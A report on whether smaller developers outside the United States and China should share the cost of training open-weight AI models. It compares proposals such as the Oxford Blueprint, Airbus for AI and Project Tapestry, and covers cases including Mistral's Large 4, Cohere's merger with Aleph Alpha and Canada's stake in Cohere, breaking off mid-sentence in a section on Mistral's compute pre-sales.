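# Open-weight AI models and shared training costs among smaller developers outside the United States and China

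## What open-weight models are and why training costs invite sharing

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own computers. Most of the strongest models are closed, which means they stay on the developer's servers and customers use them by sending requests. Nearly all frontier developers, those building the most capable models at a given time, are in the United States and China. Some smaller organisations in other countries also train large models, and many of them publish the weights.

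Training an advanced model is a large one-time expense, after which copying it costs almost nothing. The smaller developers, and the governments that fund some of them, therefore face two linked choices: whether to share the cost of training and whether to publish the finished model.

### How developers make a model

A language model generates text one fragment at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple calculating units. The weights start out random. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's output with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about a trillion weights. At one or two bytes each, they take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

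Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model learns from a very large body of text, and often from images and sound too. This takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning both the computing work and the chips that do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts pretraining at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes a smaller run, in which Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips in about two months. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

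Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. This stage needs less compute than pretraining but more human labour, and partners who share only a base model still have to pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Mistral's experience fits this finding. It added three weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%.

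Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Every answer uses chips and electricity, and models that write out long chains of intermediate reasoning use more of both. The computing needed also depends on a model's design. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its trillion weights for each fragment of text, so an answer takes far less computing than the model's full size suggests.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

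Publishing a model's weights is one of several degrees of openness. At the closed end, a developer may offer only an app, let customers send requests from their own software, or let them adjust the model on its servers. In each case, the developer can change the model, raise the price or cut off access. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. This protects users if the developer changes its mind, but it also lets people remove the model's safeguards more easily and without being seen.

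People who download only a model's weights cannot see how it was made. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data. The developer of a fully open model publishes the training data, the code and records of the development work along with the weights.

| What a user can do | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
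|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | Only through the developer or its chosen hosts | On any hardware large enough | On any hardware large enough |
| Inspect it | Only the answers | The weights and internal calculations | Weights, data, code and training records |
| Adapt it | Only if the developer offers that service | By further training on the user's own data | The same, knowing what the model has already learned from |
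| Retrain it from scratch | No | No | Yes, if the user can pay for the compute |

A fully open release includes the training recipe, but anyone who wants to follow it must pay for the training run again, so the last cell comes with a large condition.

Many developers call their open-weight models "open source", a term with a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has one for AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, along with the weights, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can withhold data that they cannot lawfully or practically share, so the definition is slightly less strict than "fully open" as defined above. Few releases meet even this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open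 Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data information that the definition requires. Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, is typical. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) entry lists public weights for both the base model and the finished assistant, under a permissive licence, but no training data or training code. Some companies use their own licences, which may limit who can use the weights commercially.

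Open-weight models trail closed ones by a "capability lag", the time they take to match a level that closed models reached first. Mozilla estimates this lag at a little over four months, and the research group Epoch AI estimates it at four. That lag is for the best open-weight models in the world, most of which are Chinese, so it gives little indication of how far behind a typical French, Indian or Korean model is.

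### Who the smaller developers are

In this report, middle powers are countries other than the United States and China with enough money, skills or computing to influence AI development. Some authors call them bridge powers, and definitions vary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses "middle power" for places that host no frontier developer but still influence how others deploy and regulate AI. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train and release general models, but estimates as of July 2026 put both below the threshold in California's frontier AI law, which is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.

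Both companies are mid-sized developers: organisations that train their own large models with far less money and computing than the leading American and Chinese laboratories. The main ones are:

- Mistral, a French company, which published the weights of Large 4 in October 2026 after training it from scratch in its own European data centres.
- Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses and governments. Cohere's *Model Card for Command A+* lists an open-weight model of 218 billion parameters. In September 2026 Cohere signed an agreement to combine with Germany's Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval.
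- The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research effort by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* is a fully open model in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training data spans more than 1,000 languages.
- OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, with EU funding, that is building open models for Europe's languages.
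- AI Singapore, a national research programme behind the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. Recent versions start from models that other developers released.
- BharatGen, an Indian academic project with government funding, led from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.
- Sarvam, an Indian start-up that trains models for the country's languages.
- Several South Korean companies, among them LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, some with government support.
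- Two institutes in the United Arab Emirates: the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

The list includes companies that need revenue and public projects that need government funding. This difference matters for both choices, since a company that releases its weights may be giving away the product it sells.

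### What a model costs, and when

The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, spread across several kinds of expense.

Staff are the researchers and engineers who design the model and keep the training going. Data costs include collecting and cleaning text, licensing some of it, and paying people to write or grade examples. Experiments are the small trial runs that settle the design and the larger runs that fail. The final training run produces the released model. It is the easiest part to measure, and a published "training cost" often covers only this run. A developer that rents computing pays for chips and buildings through the rental price of its experiments, final run and inference, so adding them separately would count them twice. A developer that owns them pays up front and can use the same chips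 for the next model or for inference, which is the sixth part of the cost.

Only the cost of inference grows directly with use. Serving twice as many people takes roughly twice the computing, and eventually more chips and buildings to house them. The developer pays for the data, the experiments, the final training run and most of the research staff once per model, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. But models become outdated quickly, so a developer that wants to stay close to the frontier must pay all these costs again with each generation.

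If F is the one-off cost, N the number of users and c the cost of serving one user over the model's life, then:

average cost per user = F/N + c

Suppose the training cost F is $400 million and the cost per user c is $10. With a million users, the average cost is $410 each, nearly all of it for training. With 10 million users it is $50, and with 100 million it is $14. A developer with a small home market therefore faces a high average cost. It can lower that average by finding more users or by sharing F with others, though neither reduces c.

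### Five developers, one model

If five hypothetical developers each spend $400 million on similar base models, together they spend $2 billion on five models that do much the same things. In pooling, several organisations or countries contribute money, compute, data or staff to one training effort. If the five developers jointly train one such model and split the cost equally, each pays $80 million and saves $320 million. If each has two million users and c is $10 as before, the average cost per user falls from $210 to $50.

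The developers could also maintain their current spending and put the whole $2 billion into one training run. Each would still pay $400 million but get a base model with five times the budget. Compute could grow more than fivefold, because staff and data costs need not rise in proportion. The model's ability would grow by much less, since each further improvement takes a larger increase in compute than the one before. The developers could also choose an option in between, such as a $1 billion model at $200 million each.

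Joint projects bring meetings, delays and compromises, but the shared version of the $400 million model could cost up to five times as much as planned before the five partners would have done better alone. This assumes that a single base model would suit all of them and that they would stop training their own. Both assumptions are open to doubt. One partner may want a model that is strong in Hindi, and another a small model that runs on cheap hardware. A country that joins the pool and also keeps its national programme adds $80 million to its spending.

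If the five partners release their weights, a sixth developer can use the same base model without helping to pay for it, which economists call free-riding. The extra copy costs the partners almost nothing and spreads F over more users, so the world as a whole gets more for the same money. But the five partners still pay all of F, and each can see that it would have spent less as the sixth developer.

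### Three views, and where they part

Some people argue that middle powers should jointly pay for one strong open model, which is the pooled case above with governments as the partners. Others would have each country back companies that release their own models, accepting some duplication in return for competition and local control. A third group would have middle powers leave pretraining to others, adapt or buy the resulting models, and spend their money on post-training, inference and use. Current practice is closer to the second and third approaches than to the first. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that most developers of open language models collaborate little with outsiders before release.

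The three camps disagree about values to some extent, but much of the dispute turns on questions that evidence can help with:

- How much does a competitive model cost, and could a group of middle powers pay? The case for a joint model is strongest if the price is too high for one country and still within reach of several. A much lower price favours national companies, and a much higher one leaves only adapting or buying.
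- Can partners train one model in many places? Few of them have a single site large enough. Low-communication training, in which several sites work on one model and exchange updates only occasionally, might let them combine what they have. Some also hold data that cannot leave the country.
- What have joint projects achieved so far? The best-known early one, BLOOM, drew more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries.
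- How would partners divide the bill, and should the weights go to everyone or only to those who paid?
- Can a company that publishes its weights earn enough to train the next model?
- Does holding the weights make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers, or does the dependence move to chips, to cloud services and to whoever releases the next model?

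## The case for one shared model paid for by many countries

According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but middle powers together can keep some control over the technology they depend on. Supporters of a shared model also believe that a group of middle powers could train one at or near the frontier, and that relying on foreign models instead would be a serious risk.

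### The Oxford Blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the fullest version of this argument. Its 29 signatories include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. They argue that middle powers must either depend on foreign AI or risk falling behind economically and militarily. If they depend on it, a foreign supplier can cut off access, copy sensitive data or keep its best models to itself.

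The memo compares four ways to get frontier AI: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing national companies and forming a multinational partnership. Only the partnership rates well on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost together. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first three options already exist and have visible faults, while the partnership is rated on what it is meant to do. Abecassis and colleagues also rate open models lower for trailing closed ones by more than six months, though elsewhere in the memo they put the lag at three months for some abilities. Current estimates put the best open-weight models around four months behind.

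Abecassis and colleagues argue that training is worth sharing because it is a one-off cost, while each country can pay for its own inference. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a plain-language version on an OECD website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. After counting the public supercomputers and AI data centres that European countries have built or planned, Abecassis and colleagues judge that members could probably train a frontier model within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. They would also keep rented foreign computing to a minimum, since another government could cut it off, though the chips would still be mostly American.

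They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They think a well-funded project with a public mission could "call home" a large share of them. The count is generous. It uses Google Scholar profiles with the label "machine learning", and it includes people who left Europe or India long ago and now work for American companies. Citations also measure the influence of papers, not experience running very large training projects. They also say Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite plentiful chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. That supports their point that talent matters, but it also shows how hard recruiting may be, since Meta could offer both high pay and plenty of compute.

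The claimed advantage in data is smaller. Most training text is public, so the partners would have no special access to it. The expensive data comes from experts who label examples and grade answers, and the partners could pay for this work once instead of several times. They could also add government and industrial data that rivals cannot get. However, much of the expert labelling is for post-training, and according to the memo, members' own companies would probably do much of that stage. To get the full saving, the partners would have to share the labelled data as well as the base model.

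Since the partners cannot outspend American companies, Abecassis and colleagues want them to make a few technical bets. The partnership would run many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. It would look for new methods in areas such as reasoning, and concentrate on reliability, which the memo describes as an unmet need in industries that cannot tolerate errors. The precedents are DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost, though both were still below it by the memo's own account.

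The institution would have a few core sites, fewer than there are member countries, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff. They might all receive the same licensing rights, or rights in proportion to what they put in. Their companies would do less pretraining and more post-training and product development. The memo leaves most of the harder questions, including voting and ownership, to the founding members.

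### Airbus for AI

Three months before the Blueprint, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) made a more commercial proposal in *Airbus for AI*. It is modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with American companies. They have little faith in research consortia, and they rate OpenEuroLLM and proposals for a "CERN for AI" poorly on competitiveness because such projects have limited access to capital and weak incentives to make a product. They think national laboratories tend to produce models that hardly anyone uses. Private companies also struggle. In mid-2025, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market.

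Tan and colleagues propose a joint enterprise called the Public AI Company. Each country would choose at least one organisation to take part, such as Mistral, Cohere, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center or Japan's RIKEN research institute. The joint company would pretrain the model, share chips and expertise among its members, and sell access under one brand through one interface. The national organisations would adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these organisations to national airlines. Spanish, Japanese and Nordic AI companies would each own and operate their own post-trained model, just as Iberia and Japan Airlines operate aircraft that other companies built.

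Ownership of the joint company is less clear. Tan and colleagues consider a full merger, a cooperative and a looser federation, and expect a custom arrangement. Governments could buy shares, promise to use the company's services, or give it access to public data and computers.

Tan and colleagues want the company to start by building demand for existing models rather than by training a $2 billion frontier model, because the world already has plenty of good open models. Ten people could make a first prototype in three months, using about $150,000 of computing. This would be a cheap way to test whether anyone wants the product, but it would not show whether the members could train a frontier model together.

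Joshua Tan and Jacob Taylor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, emphasise openness more in an October 2025 essay in the Taipei Times. The joint laboratory they propose would pretrain a family of open base models and give them away as basic infrastructure. National laboratories, universities and companies such as Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70% of their pretraining money into post-training, distribution and specialised products. Tan and Taylor do not explain how they reached the 70% figure. The remaining 30% or more might go to the joint laboratory, or to pretraining that members still want to do themselves.

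Supporters of a shared model point to Apertus, the Swiss open model, as a working example. Cloud companies and public computing centres in several countries, including Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia, share the work of running it for the public. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan also cite a cross-border prototype as evidence that countries can build and govern AI infrastructure together, and they sketch a 36-month plan for a small coalition. But the Apertus hosts pooled inference after Swiss institutions had trained the model. It is much harder for countries to agree on what to train and share the cost of training it.

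### A consortium of companies

Nathan Lambert also sees a need for a consortium, but for different reasons. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, he is thinking mainly of companies, wherever they are, and does not argue from national independence. He expects the rising cost of training a competitive model to reach billions of dollars. As models become more valuable, a company also loses more sales by giving away its best one. He therefore expects fewer and fewer companies to release models close to the frontier. His evidence includes Meta's shift away from its open Llama models, senior departures from two open-model groups (Alibaba's Qwen and the American institute Ai2), and the shaky finances of Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

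More businesses are relying on open weights and will want to secure a supply. Lambert thinks many would each pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough of them joined. In return, they could get early access or influence decisions such as model sizes.

Lambert expects a growing number of companies to release small models, because a small model that customers can adapt to narrow tasks does not compete with its maker's best product. He wants researchers to study how such models can work alongside closed agents. If he is right about the releases, a ministry that needs a cheap model for one task in one language may not need a consortium, and the case for pooling would apply mostly to large, general models.

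Lambert's own first instinct is that a consortium would fail, because training a model takes intense focus and a single vision, and a consortium has to please everyone. He expects economic pressure to overcome this problem but does not really answer it. That is weak support for the word "inevitable", since companies could also use older open models or buy closed ones. For now, the chipmaker Nvidia pays for much of this work through its Nemotron models, because wide use of AI sells chips. Lambert warned in April that Nvidia might stop. He called the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 a major setback for American open models, although Nvidia still has financial reasons to support them.

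### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, an international association in which IBM plays a leading part, has begun to organise a shared model. It held a planning workshop in Paris in May 2026 with about 30 people, including researchers from BharatGen, AI Singapore and the Swiss AI Initiative. Its *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) sets out a plan in which partners start with a shared base model and each continues training it on its own data. A partner can then send back the changes to the weights without sharing its data. Reviewers decide which changes to combine into a new base model, every partner receives it, and the cycle repeats.

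Each partner also owns its derivatives, the versions it has adapted to its own language, laws or industry, and can decide how much of its data to share. It could open some data to everyone and let the consortium use other data for training but not redistribute it. It could also train on data kept on its own computers and send back only the weight changes, or keep some data entirely for its own derivatives.

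Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic, who helped organise the workshop, calls the guiding principle "anti-capture", meaning that partners should not lose what they have built because someone else changes strategy. He wants the technical design to guarantee this, because contracts and promises may not hold. A partner that already has the weights can go on using them whatever the others do, but it cannot make the others pay for the next model or accept the changes it wants in that model.

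That gives the reviewers a lot of power. Dean Wampler of IBM proposed borrowing rules from open-source software, including a full history of contributions, a way to undo any of them, and named maintainers with the right to review changes. The workshop did not settle who the maintainers would be. The AI Alliance was still working out the project's legal form, governance and funding, and had not yet chosen a starting model. It expected the first partner models in 2027.

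### Two designs with a single centre

Two other proposals would put the money, chips and staff into one organisation rather than a loose federation of this kind, but they are based on opposite assumptions about the United States.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted publicly in July 2025) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. Its closest comparison is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies who shared the cost. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. The US government would make the final decisions after informing or consulting the other partners. Their influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from their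 freedom to leave.

If the first training run went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Belfield accepts that this could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one, which he calls a concentration of power. He thinks the partnership would still be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to companies or to one government. He ranks it as the least feasible of the three.

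The partnership would not publish the model's weights. Users could send requests to a central service, or the partnership could transfer the weights under guard to licensed organisations in member countries. Inspectors would then check that nobody copied the model or gave it dangerous abilities through further training. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that sends uranium to power stations. A middle power would get access to a very strong model, but on terms that the US government could change.

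Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, starts from the fear that Washington would cut off access to American models. He wrote the essay in June 2026, just after the US government had told Anthropic to disable access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, an order Rose (2026) mentions in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*. In Leicht's account, officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and barely considered the effect on allies. He reasons that if frontier AI is decisive and access to American models is unreliable, a country needs its own frontier model, which no middle power can pay for alone.

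Leicht's coalition would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. It would spend about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on roughly three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, and about $65 billion on staff. Another $80 billion would pay for measures to keep voters' support, such as electricity subsidies. Leicht says his figures could be far off, but he believes the order of magnitude is right. Abecassis and colleagues, by comparison, mention tens of billions for infrastructure.

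Leicht would concentrate nearly everything in one laboratory, organised like a private company. It would absorb staff from Mistral, Cohere and others without keeping those companies' structures, and take over public supercomputers from the researchers who now use them. Member countries would threaten to withhold supplies, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips, if the United States blocked chip sales to the project. They might also have to protect the laboratory's home market from American competitors.

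The proposal does not include publishing the weights. Governments and high-security users in the coalition would be the first customers, and companies that invested might get exclusive access. The public would own the laboratory and could later sell some of its shares. This suggests a closed model, because giving the weights away would reduce the revenue and share value that are supposed to repay taxpayers.

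Leicht and the Blueprint also disagree about the value of a project that fails to reach the frontier. The Blueprint argues that it would still leave its members with skilled people, better data and useful infrastructure. Leicht thinks it would be pointless as a response to American unreliability, because a second-rate model won't make up for the best ones if Washington restricts them, and importing is cheaper if it doesn't. Who is right depends on how much of AI's value comes from the most capable models. A hospital or tax office may get most of what it needs from a model that is six months behind, but a cyberdefence agency may not.

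Leicht does not expect his plan to happen. He says readers can take it as a blueprint or as proof that the idea is hopeless, and he prefers negotiating access to American models. In a hostile account, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) says Leicht's later essay "Alliance Engine" favours closer integration with American laboratories.

### Can governments decide fast enough?

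AI developers release new models every few months, and a group of governments can easily take longer than that to agree on a budget. Supporters of pooling recognize this problem. Tan and colleagues cite Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, which funding disputes delayed for years, and Gaia-X, a European cloud project that they consider politically driven and inefficient.

They propose starting with two to four laboratories instead of twenty, and letting managers make commercial decisions. No country would have a permanent quota of the work, and the company would have a plan for closing down if it missed its targets. The AI Alliance wants technical work on Tapestry to begin while the institution is still being set up. Abecassis and colleagues propose that appointed leaders run the project day to day under government supervision, but they give little detail about how this would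 work.

Leicht proposes that each government appoint a senior "project czar" with a team of AI policy experts. The czars would carry messages between the governments and the laboratory but take no part in its technical work. Members would hand over most of their contribution in advance, in a form they could not easily take back, so that a change of government would do less damage. Belfield would let the United States decide, because he thinks both consensus and voting risk deadlock. Members would also approve the money one cluster at a time, which makes the first commitment smaller.

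Most of these arrangements speed up decisions by giving each member less say, but influence is a large part of what members would be paying for. A government that cannot influence the training data or the safety rules may wonder how joining differs from buying a model abroad. The arrangements also do little to speed up the initial decision to pay. Tan and colleagues can build a prototype without high-level approval, but a frontier model would need it, and Leicht's plan needs several cabinets to commit enormous sums before there are any results.

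The most recent test is in Europe, where seven countries launched a joint non-profit laboratory called EFAI on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a historic public-private initiative. It will receive public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Initial funding exceeds €1 billion and work should start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. European governments can therefore agree on a joint laboratory, but this one is several hundred times smaller than Leicht's and has a different purpose. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written news summary, describes research into new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.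 This research is closer to the Blueprint's technical bets than to one shared language model.

### Pooling and releasing are separate choices

The proposals agree on sharing the cost of training, but they differ widely on who should get the result.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Member countries, in money, compute, data or staff | Founders decide; the memo assumes licensing for illustration |
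| Tan and colleagues | Governments, with national companies and laboratories | National members, for their own versions; public release undecided |
| Taylor and Tan's Taipei Times essay | Governments and private partners | Everyone |
| Lambert in Interconnects | Companies that rely on open models | Everyone, perhaps with early access for those who pay |
| Project Tapestry, AI Alliance | Partners and outside funders, not yet settled | Partners; the project describes itself as open |
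| Belfield | The United States, its allies and companies | At most, licensed organisations in member countries |
| Leicht | Mainly member governments | No release planned |

The main arguments for pooling resources are that training is expensive, good researchers are scarce, and a group of countries can resist foreign pressure better than one country can. These arguments hold just as well if the members keep the model to themselves, and Belfield and Leicht, who accept all three, would keep the model closed.

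The arguments for releasing a model's weights apply whether or not countries share its cost. Swiss institutions released Apertus, and Mistral released Large 4, without a multinational pool. Since copies are nearly free, a public funder gets more benefit for the same money by letting everyone have the weights. Outsiders can study the model, and Lambert points out that research into how models work internally relies heavily on fully open ones. Users also keep the model if its developer later changes policy.

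Middle-power governments care most about the argument for independence from foreign suppliers. This is a good reason for each member to hold a copy of the weights, so that no partner can cut it off, but it does not require giving copies to non-members.

A joint model that reached the frontier could also be harder to release openly. Abecassis and colleagues warn against relying on other countries' open models partly because they expect security agencies to oppose publishing any model powerful enough to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The partnership's members would face the same pressure from their own security agencies.

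## The case for national companies that release their own models

Mistral trained Large 4 and published its weights without first getting several governments to agree on a budget. People who would rather back companies than a joint public laboratory highly value the speed this allows. A company can change its plans in a week, loses customers if its model is poor, and can raise money from investors as well as taxpayers. On this view, governments should invest in such companies, buy from them and lend them computing power, and accept that several will do similar work.

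In a comment on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, someone who co-wrote a proposal for a public laboratory, a "CERN for AI", says they have since moved away from supporting publicly funded attempts to compete at the frontier. Another commenter would rather encourage more companies like ElevenLabs and Helsing, which do not compete in general language models, than ask government bodies to take on OpenAI. Neither quite argues for national language models, and the first also doubts strategies that rely on open models.

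### Mensch's argument for staying at the frontier

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has made the case for European models most often. In May 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe had about two years to secure a share of the AI economy. According to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, he argued that AI is now the profitable part of cloud computing, and that Europe should win that part first and then expand into cheaper services such as storage. His reason was that a company with little volume and thin margins can never grow enough to compete.

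He went further in October in an essay called "Build or surrender", responding to European leaders, including Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who want to concentrate on using AI and leave the most advanced models to others. He called this "a fundamental mistake" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). His main example is the internet. Europeans built applications on American-owned platforms, and European companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. That figure covers all kinds of software and storage, so European language models could win back only some of it.

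Mensch expects dependence on AI to be worse. Nobody owns the protocols that carry web pages, but a closed model has an owner who sets the terms. The American order in June that cut off Anthropic's strongest models gave him a good example. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay. "Make sure that you can actually own that technology," Mensch told Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* A bank with a model's weights on its own computers could have kept using that model during the suspension.

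Mensch also has a commercial reason for wanting customers to hold the weights. When a company connects a closed model to its internal documents, the provider can see and learn from them, which Mensch says gives the provider "immense leverage". Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, points out that he offered no evidence for his most serious charge, that providers use this information to choose which customers to compete with. She adds that the argument also promotes Mistral's own products.

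Customers who want weights can already download Chinese ones, often for free, but Mensch argues in the essay that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral-Chef*). Users can keep the model they have, but they have no say in what its developer releases next, when, or under which licence. Huxiu's account of the debate adds that a frontier laboratory gives researchers and founders a reason to stay, and that the skill of training large models tends to remain at its headquarters.

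Cornelißen accepts most of this and applies it to Mistral too. A company in Cologne that uses a model from Paris still depends on an outside supplier, although under more convenient laws. When Mistral announced Large 4 on 6 October, it promised the weights by the end of the month but did not name a licence, so customers had to wait to learn the terms. Cornelißen thinks the cost of switching to another supplier is a better measure of independence.

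Nearly all of Mensch's reasons would also support a joint European laboratory, which could publish weights, keep researchers in Europe and resist foreign pressure too. The case for a company therefore depends on how companies raise money and make decisions, and on whether they produce good models. Mistral's record on model quality is mixed. Nolan wrote in August that its models were not competitive with the best American models or with some Chinese ones. Two months later, Saillofest (2026) reported in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* that Large 4 had moved France up to third among countries in model strength.

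### Merging: Cohere and Aleph Alpha

A company that trains its own model still has to pay the large one-off cost described earlier. It can spread that cost without a treaty, by merging with another company, selling shares to a government or getting customers to commit early.

In April 2026, Cohere announced that it would merge with the German company Aleph Alpha. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Cohere's shareholders would hold about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* therefore treats the deal as an acquisition that both governments preferred to call a merger. The German newspaper Handelsblatt estimated the combined company's value at $20 billion, compared with about $7 billion for Cohere and about $3 billion for Aleph Alpha at their previous funding rounds.

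Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the final agreement on 16 September. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research centre in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 employees. Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha, will become chief research officer. Regulators still had to approve the deal, which the companies expected to complete by the end of the year. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Cohere was in the final steps of completing the deal on 29 October.

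The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland, holds more than 20% of Aleph Alpha, and that its cloud service, STACKIT, will host Cohere's systems. Schwarz is also leading Cohere's next funding round, to which it has promised about $600 million. It can therefore gain both as a shareholder and as the models' cloud host, and some of its investment may come back as hosting fees.

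The merger probably saves less on training than its size suggests. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, notes that Aleph Alpha had already moved from frontier models to software that helps organisations use AI, so there were no longer two large pretraining budgets to combine. Cohere mainly gains German staff, customers and computing. In the earlier formula, the training cost F stays about the same, while N, the number of users who help pay for it, rises.

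### Canada becomes a shareholder

On 29 October 2026 the Canadian government agreed to buy shares in Cohere worth up to C$1.6 billion, or about US$1.14 billion. It will pay in stages and require regular reports on the company's progress. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere promises in return to:

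- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030;
- remain incorporated in Canada and keep its Canadian headquarters;
- pay for research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates;
- continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Prime Minister Mark Carney describes the purchase as commercial, meaning the government invests alongside private shareholders and hopes to share in the profits. It is part of a funding round in which Cohere wants to raise up to C$7 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that the round would value the company at C$35.7 billion, and that Nvidia and the investment arm of the telephone company Bell are also taking part. Cohere has completed only the first stage and won't say how much investors have committed, although its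 finance chief told Bloomberg that this stage included "most of it".

At that valuation, C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company. A shareholder of that size usually can't decide much by voting. The staged payments may give the government more influence, since it could hold back money if the jobs or data centres did not appear. But none of the five conditions requires Cohere to publish its models' weights.

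The conditions also bring back a familiar problem: each government in a joint project wants its share of the work. Canada has asked for jobs, data centres and a headquarters. In its September announcement, Cohere (2026) reaffirmed a commitment to invest in both Canada and Germany. If money runs short, its managers will have to satisfy two governments, much as the managers of a multinational laboratory would.

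C$1.6 billion is about €1 billion at the exchange rate Soltys uses, so one government has offered one company nearly as much as seven countries and their private partners have gathered for EFAI, their joint laboratory. That supports the claim that governments find it easier to pay for something at home. But €1 billion is still not much money for frontier AI. Mistral alone planned to spend that much on research and development in 2026, according to French Tech Journal. When France announced €655 million of AI investment in June, Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) called the sum derisory beside the hundreds of billions spent in the United States.

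### Selling computing before it exists

Mistral has raised more from private investors. The Dutch chip-machine maker ASML led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025, and a year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion. In August 2026 it added a different source of support, which it calls European Compute Units. These are advance orders for capacity in data centres that Mistral has mostly not yet built. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* and The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* explain how they work:

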